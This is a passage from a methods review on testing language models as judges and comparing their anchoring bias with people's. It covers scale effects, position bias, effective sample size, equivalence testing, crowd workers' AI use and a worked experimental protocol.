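The human labels may have favored joint scoring in that experiment. Each annotator judged all five qualities of a pair together, so a general impression could have affected their answers too. A model with a similar halo effect would then agree with the annotators more often without judging the individual qualities any better.

It is also unclear whether models have a stronger halo effect than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve models with human essay markers. On one set of essays, the models' halo effect was about as strong as that of the more affected human markers. On two other sets, no model showed a stronger effect than the more affected of the two human markers. The human figures varied greatly depending on how they were calculated.

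### The choice of scale

Changing only the numbers on a scale can change the score a language model gives. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales and converted the results to a range of 0 to 100. Fourteen percent of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on a scale from 0 to 5. Scores for tasks that require judgment, such as assessing writing, changed more often than scores for answers that are right or wrong.

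Scores changed most on unusual scales. After conversion to a 100-point scale, 82% of the scores given on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 differed from the 0-to-5 scores by more than 10 points. A preference for round numbers could explain much of this. If a judge gives an excellent answer 7 instead of 7.2, the converted score is 80 instead of 100. Stureborg and colleagues had already found that on a scale from 1 to 100, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave scores such as 90 and 95 far more often than 92.

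No scale is clearly best for every task. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with experts most closely on a scale from 1 to 10, but tested only summaries. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 when it combined several tasks.

### Which safeguards carry over

Hiding earlier scores works for models as it does for people. Comparing the plain and prior-score prompts tests this directly, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving such information out where possible. A company can still record the attempt number and old score elsewhere. Yang also recommends withholding expected error counts unless the aim is to test how a model responds to them.

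Judging each item separately works better for models than for crowd workers, who remember the previous item. A model can start each item in a new conversation, which removes the effect of earlier items completely but costs more and prevents useful comparisons. Frohmann and colleagues found that seeing several documents together helped with finding support for an answer, but not with judging relevance.

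If the items must share a prompt, researchers can score them in several random orders and average the results, as they would with crowd workers. Xu and colleagues tested a version of this in which they varied the order of the score options. Averaging mainly helped models with a strong position bias. For the models it helped, three random orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. For pairs of answers, two calls cover both orders. Frohmann and colleagues trained a scorer to give the same document similar scores in different orders. Its selections from a single order were more stable than those of a model without this training averaged over ten orders.

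*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a counterpart to practice items, in which the prompt includes an example with its score to keep the judge's scoring consistent. The example is a deliberate anchor, but all four answers to a question get the same one, so it should distort their ranking less than showing a different prior score with each answer would.

Labels can be unreliable even when every item gets the same prompt wording. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small changes such as rewording the prompt or switching models could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend using several prompts, several models and repeated samples, and reporting how much the labels vary.

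Adding more judges, like hiring more crowd workers, does not remove the errors they share. Mikhailov and colleagues found that a majority vote of their five best judges did slightly worse than the best judge alone. On comparisons that one of the five got wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time. In 9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that the human annotator had rejected.

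## How to design a fair comparison of people and models

Few experiments so far have given people and models the same test, so most can't show whether the two respond alike. Even with the same anchor, their estimates may differ for reasons unrelated to anchoring if the model has memorized the answer or only the people had a practice question.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) uses a distinction from linguistics to explain the problem. Competence is what someone or something can do, and performance is what they do on a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they may only have poor control of their hands. Babies stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them objects that float without support.

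Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, some image-recognition programs must pick from a fixed list of labels, and they give patches of visual noise seemingly absurd ones, such as "crossword puzzle". When people had to pick from such labels too, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. A fair test can also confirm a difference. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found no unfair constraint that could explain the result.

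### What to compare, and what counts as an error

People and models can match in the direction, size or distribution of their estimates, so researchers should decide which to compare before collecting data. Otherwise they can try all three and report whichever matches. To compare size, they can use the logarithmic anchoring index, which works well for quantities such as weights and distances if people and the model see the same anchors.

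A study also needs a standard for what counts as an error. If participants know the anchor is random, the standard is an anchoring index of 0. If the anchor is informative, some movement toward it is sensible, and the hint explanation gives the right amount.

Accuracy and similarity to people are different standards too. For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 117 people to 30 questions from each of nine AI benchmarks. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. A model with a perfect score on that test would answer very differently from the people who took it. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend using people's answers as the standard when testing whether a model is humanlike.

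### Items that are new to the model

Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, warns against using famous test questions, even with minor changes. A model's training data probably includes many discussions of Tversky and Kahneman's African countries question. The model could recall the right answer or reproduce the published bias, and neither would show how it responds to an unfamiliar anchor. Replacing the wheel of fortune with a slot machine may not help, because the rest of the question is still recognizable.

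Ivanova's main example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions meant to test general knowledge. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it's too small, and the test-taker has to decide what is too small. By 2020, language models were getting over 90% of the items right. Researchers then deleted the first half of each sentence, or the words for the two objects, so that nobody could work out the answer. Models still did better than chance, so some of their success came from word associations.

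A new question about an old fact still has its answer in the training data. Researchers can more safely ask about things they have measured themselves, such as the weight of a particular packed suitcase. This reduces the known-answer problem, in which a model looks resistant to anchors because it can recall the answer. People should write the questions, since questions written by a model may be unusually easy for a model to answer. Once the questions are online, later models may be trained on them, so a follow-up study will need new ones.

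### Equal instructions and context

People often get more help than models before a test begins. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes Lampinen's case study of an earlier grammar experiment. In that experiment, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

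In an anchoring experiment, the numbers in an example can act as anchors, so researchers should give people and models the same examples or no examples at all.

Discussion between participants can also give people an advantage. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean labeled political texts using the same written instructions as 13 language models. They didn't discuss difficult cases with each other, because that would have given them information the models lacked. They acknowledge, however, that a trained team would probably have agreed more often.

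Testing conditions can change whether people or models score higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people online, 20 people in person and 20 models the same questions about images from ten benchmarks. Thirteen models beat people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterward, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. With another 33 people, offering the original two to five answer options instead of two lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points.

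Readers often can't tell which conditions a study used. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports on such benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score and 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took the human test and how it differed from the model's. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people and algorithms should complete the same trials, and that the people should be new to the task.

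A model can refer back to the anchor at any point while answering, so the anchor should stay on people's screens until they answer. If people aren't allowed to look things up, the model shouldn't have web search. Written reasoning has no exact human equivalent, so it makes sense to test the model with and without it. The main comparison should use the model's written answers, since people don't produce log-probabilities.

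### A new conversation for each condition

Many anchoring experiments have a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one version of a question. Someone who saw both the high and the low anchor might guess the purpose of the study or try to be consistent. The equivalent for a model is a new conversation for each condition. If both versions appear in one conversation, the model may repeat its first answer and look resistant to the second anchor.

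People usually answer several questions in a session, while researchers tend to send a model each question separately. The people's answers may then show order effects that the model's answers can't show. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by giving the model the same series of questions in one conversation, or by using only each person's first answer.

Separate conversations create another problem, because the model can assume different background details in each one. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o-mini to act as a customer considering one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. When they raised the price, the model also gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time and for what a competing product cost. In an experiment with real customers, random assignment keeps their past the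 same on average at every price. The simulated customer's past changed with the price, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of price.

The model's willingness to buy implausibly rose with the price before falling. Among about 1,000 people who answered similar questions, fewer were willing to buy as the price rose. Describing the customer's age, income and other details helped but didn't solve the problem. Mentioning a competitor's price held that price constant, but could also make the model give it more weight than a real shopper would. Gui and Toubia's solution is to tell the model how the experiment works, including that the price varies. This improved the predictions of every model they tested.

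The same thing could happen with anchors. Like a person, a model may take a low minimum wage as a sign that living costs are low.

Gui and Toubia wanted to predict people's behavior, so they could reasonably give the model information that people didn't have. But a study comparing how strongly people and models anchor should tell both groups the same things. Telling both that the number is random removes most of the reason to treat it as informative, without revealing the rest of the design.

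### Order, labels and controls

A preference for an answer option's position or letter can look like anchoring. If the options always run from low to high, a model that favors the last option will seem to follow high anchors and resist low ones. To prevent this, researchers should use each option order and each set of labels equally often in every condition, as Huang did when crossing answer order with wording. Asking for a typed number also avoids the problem. Researchers should randomize the order of the questions for each person and each conversation.

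The control condition should differ from the others only in the anchor. If the anchored prompt also includes a statement that a text is a revision, or an instruction to reread the question, that wording may cause the shift in answers. The control also provides each group's baseline, which matters when people and the model answer differently without an anchor, as they did in the minimum-wage experiment.

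### Why repeated calls are not participants

A researcher can ask a model the same question 1,000 times in a few minutes, but these answers don't replace 1,000 participants. They all come from one model, so the researcher learns nothing about how other models would respond. The single question may also be unusual, which is a problem even with 1,000 human participants.

When each item gets several calls, the effective sample size shows how many independent answers would carry the same information:

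effective sample size = nm ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of items and m is the number of calls per item. The within-item correlation, r, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between items. Before r is calculated, the answers need a common scale, such as how far each one moved toward its anchor. Otherwise r will mostly reflect differences in the size of the things being estimated, such as mountains and trees.

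With 20 items, 100 calls per item and r = 0.5, the 2,000 calls carry as much information as 2,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 40, independent answers. Treating the calls as independent would make the standard error about seven times too small, and a researcher could easily mistake the quirks of a few items for a general effect.

The table shows other designs with the same r.

| Items | Calls per item | Total calls | Effective sample size |
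|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 40 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 364 |

The effective sample size can't exceed n ÷ r, however many calls a researcher makes. For 20 items, that limit is 40. Spreading the same 2,000 calls over 200 items makes the effective sample size nine times as large. At a temperature of 0, a model may give the same answer every time, in which case r is 1 and 100 calls on an item provide no more information than one.

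The formula applies to conclusions about questions of the same general kind. If a researcher only wants to know how a model answers those 20 questions, the extra calls do help.

### Variation among people and within a model

Answers from 100 people vary partly because people have different knowledge and opinions, while answers from 100 calls to one model vary because the program samples from a single set of probabilities. Identical sets of answers can therefore mean different things. If half the people say 20 and half say 100, each person may be quite sure, but a model that gives the same split across its calls is inconsistent.

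Ying and colleagues illustrate this with a famous photograph of a dress that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold. People disagree about the colors, but hardly any of them are unsure. Ying and colleagues recommend measuring each person's uncertainty separately, for example by asking how confident they are. Asking the same people again later also helps, because a person with a firm opinion will usually repeat it.

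Unclear instructions can add to the variation. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' labeling tasks, a clearer definition raised agreement among the three people from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The earlier disagreement came largely from confusion about the task rather than differences of opinion.

Researchers can compare whole distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half the people answer 20, half answer 100, and a model always answers 60, the distance is 40. Two random halves of the human sample will also differ a little, and the distance between them is a useful benchmark for the distance between the model and people.

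Researchers should choose the temperature in advance because it affects how much a model's answers vary. If they try several temperatures and report the one that best matches people, the match in spread is partly a result of that selection.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Dropping refusals can create an anchoring effect or hide one. Suppose a model shown a high anchor would answer 100 in half its calls and 40 in the other half, but refuses whenever it would have answered 40. The average of the remaining answers is 100 instead of 70. Researchers should report refusals separately for each condition, and do the same for people who drop out or fail attention checks.

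Answers in the wrong format cause a similar problem. One of the models in Kraishan's experiment gave a quantity instead of an option number in 7.2% of its responses, mostly on anchoring questions. Kraishan excluded these responses, which is reasonable if the format is unrelated to the anchor. But a model that copies the anchor might well write it as a quantity, and the exclusion would then remove some of the most strongly anchored responses.

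When answers have fixed limits, a researcher can replace each missing answer with the possible value least favorable to the conclusion and check whether the conclusion still holds. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* includes this check for its experiments on probabilities. In one test of hindsight bias, an effect of 1.64 percentage points was significant across the 89 complete items. When Jhang filled in the 90th this way, the effect fell to 1.14 points and was no longer significant. This method doesn't work for estimates with no upper limit, such as weights.

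### Changing model versions

Companies update their models, sometimes without changing the name. If a researcher tests all the low anchors on Monday and all the high ones on Friday, an update on Wednesday could look like anchoring. Running all the conditions in random order over the same period prevents this. Repeating some control questions throughout the study would also help reveal a change in the model.

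Researchers should report the exact model version, the settings and the dates of testing. Gui and Toubia, for example, used one fixed version of GPT-4o-mini for all their simulations. But outsiders can't always check which version a company is running. Jhang recorded the versions requested but could not verify that the services had used them. Ivanova recommends downloadable models for basic research because other researchers can test the same model years later, though using them often means giving up the most capable models.

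### Preregistration and tests for "no difference"

Publishing the analysis plan before collecting data, or preregistration, stops researchers from choosing their questions, exclusions or measures to suit the results. It is harder to enforce with models than with people, because a researcher can privately run the whole experiment in an hour and then register the version that worked. Keeping the final questions out of all preliminary tests, and saying so in the plan, makes it harder to do this by accident, though it can't stop deliberate cheating.

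The plan should also specify how large a difference would matter. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that people and models are alike. In the bartender experiment, the difference was nonsignificant, but ChatGPT's anchoring could have been the same size as people's or nearly twice as large. An equivalence test can support "no difference" by showing that any difference is smaller than a margin set in advance. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, and gives the same answer as checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

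Suppose the margin is 0.10 on the anchoring index, which is the smallest difference Jhang considered meaningful. The table shows four possible results.

| Model's index minus people's | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Alike, within the margin |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.18 | Inconclusive |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Different, but by too little to matter |
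| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.18 to 0.32 | Different by more than the margin |

The first two results have the same average difference, but only the first is evidence that the groups are similar. The margin needs a justification, because almost any two groups are "equivalent" if it is wide enough. Researchers could base it on how much people's index changes when they retake the test. In *Twin-2K-500*, people's indices fell by about 0.06 and 0.07 over three weeks, so it would make little sense to require a closer match from a model.

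### When crowd workers use AI

If crowd workers get their answers from a chatbot, a study meant to compare people with models partly compares models with models. Suppose people have an anchoring index of 0.5, the chatbot has an index of 0, and 20% of the "human" answers come from the chatbot. The human index, calculated from means, then falls to 0.4, so people look less prone to anchoring than they are and more like the model.

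Nakamura and colleagues took several precautions against this when they recruited 165 crowd workers in June 2026. Each worker labeled 20 texts from one of 15 tasks. The survey page blocked copying and pasting and contained a hidden text field that only a bot would fill in. It also had a CAPTCHA, automatic bot detection and a block on duplicate entries, on top of the recruitment platform's own checks. Workers had to pass attention checks and finish within 48 minutes.

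These measures mainly stop bots and casual copying. A worker could still photograph the screen or retype a short text into a chatbot. The researchers didn't estimate how many workers did so, but their results imply a rough upper limit. On two of the tasks, they compared labels for the ten texts the models disagreed on least. The models agreed with each other 98.6% of the time, but agreed with the crowd workers only 68.3% of the time. If about 38% of the workers' labels came from models and the rest were coin tosses, agreement would be about 68.3%. The share from models would be smaller if the rest were better than coin tosses. This assumes that any chatbots the workers used were about as consistent as the models in the study.

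The results also show why the choice of human sample matters. The study covered texts from 14 published papers, and its three researchers provided the main human labels. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, agreement averaged 0.61 among them and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between them and each model, excluding the oldest model, which did worse. On the other seven tasks, the figures were 0.28 among the researchers and 0.29 to 0.44 between the researchers and the models. On both groups of tasks, crowd workers agreed with the researchers less often than the models did.

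Nakamura and colleagues call people and recent models "observationally equivalent". This claim would be easier to judge against a margin set in advance, because whether 0.47 is equivalent to 0.61 depends on how large a difference matters. It also depends on which people are the standard. Most models look similar to the three researchers but considerably more consistent than the crowd. Researchers who compared models only with crowd workers could mistake the workers' inattention for a difference between human and machine judgment.

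Testing some people in a supervised room would help show how much participants' AI use affects the results. If online answers are closer to the model's than supervised answers are, AI use is a likely reason. The two samples should come from similar populations, since students in a laboratory may differ from crowd workers in other ways.

### A worked protocol

The following protocol would test whether a random number anchors crowd workers and one language model equally, and whether the same number does so when it comes from another person.

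**Items.** The researchers weigh, count or time 120 ordinary things and write a short description of each, such as a school backpack holding three textbooks, a lunchbox and a full water bottle. The answers have never been published, but anyone can make a reasonable guess. A calibration group of 300 people answers ten questions each, which gives 25 estimates per item, and the model answers each question 25 times. The researchers drop any item where more than half of the people's answers, or more than half of the model's, fall within 5% of the true value. They then pick 100 of the remaining items at random. The anchors for each item are the human estimates closest to the 15th and 85th percentiles.

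**Conditions.** A new group of 1,000 people takes part, each in one condition.

| Condition | What people read before estimating | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Only the description | 200 |
| Random number | A computer picked this number at random. Is the true value higher or lower? | 400 |
| Earlier estimate | Another participant gave this estimate. Is the true value higher or lower? | 400 |

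Both statements are true, because a program chooses the anchor at random from two real estimates. Some participants may still suspect that the anchor is a hint, so the experimenter asks at the end whether they used it as one.

Each person answers ten items in random order. In the two anchored conditions, five items have a low anchor and five have a high one. People type their best estimate while the anchor is still on the screen. For every person, the model completes an identical questionnaire in a new conversation, one question at a time. No item appears twice in a questionnaire, but earlier items can affect later answers from both people and the model. The first answers from each questionnaire can also be compared separately, since no earlier items could have affected them.

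The model has no web search, and its version, temperature and reasoning setting stay the same throughout. Its questionnaires run in random order during the human study. The online survey uses the same precautions against AI use as Nakamura and colleagues' study, and another 100 people from the same platform complete the questionnaires while supervised by video.

**Sample size.** Each group gives 10,000 answers, with 20 per item for each anchor and 20 per item without an anchor. Suppose the true difference in the index between the model and people has a standard deviation of 0.2 across items, and the model's estimates are as scattered as people's. The average difference would then have a standard error of about 0.034 and a 90% interval of about ±0.06. With a margin of 0.10, the study would have about an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true average difference were zero. If the 10,000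 answers covered only 20 items, that chance would be about 15%.

**Analysis.** For each item, the researchers calculate the logarithmic anchoring index from the median estimates, separately for people and the model. They subtract people's index from the model's and average the differences over the 100 items. To get a 90% interval, they draw 100 items at random 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, recalculate the average for each draw, and take the middle 90% of the results. They do the full analysis once for random-number anchors and once for anchors from earlier estimates. They also report refusals by condition, the share of answers that repeat the anchor exactly, and the Wasserstein distance between people's answers and the model's.

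The table shows what the main possible results would mean. "Near zero" means that the 90% interval for the index lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| With random numbers, people's index is clearly positive and the model's is near zero. Both follow earlier estimates. | Irrelevant numbers anchor people but not this model, although the model does use numbers that carry information. |
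| With random numbers, both indices are clearly positive and the difference lies within the margin. | Irrelevant numbers anchor both by a similar amount. |
| With random numbers, both indices are near zero. Both follow earlier estimates. | Neither is anchored much by irrelevant numbers, and both use evidence. |
| The model's index is near zero for both kinds of anchor. | The model may be too sure of its own estimates for this test to measure anchoring. |
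| The model follows random numbers as closely as earlier estimates. | The model doesn't distinguish irrelevant numbers from evidence. Many exact repeats would suggest copying. |
| The interval for the difference extends beyond the margin but includes zero. | The comparison is inconclusive and needs more items. |

Medians stop a few absurd answers from distorting the index, but they can jump when about half the answers repeat the anchor. The researchers should also calculate the index from the average logarithm of the estimates. If the two versions differ much, the answers may fall into separate groups, with some repeating the anchor and others ignoring it. It would then be better to compare the distributions of people's and the model's answers than to rely on either index.
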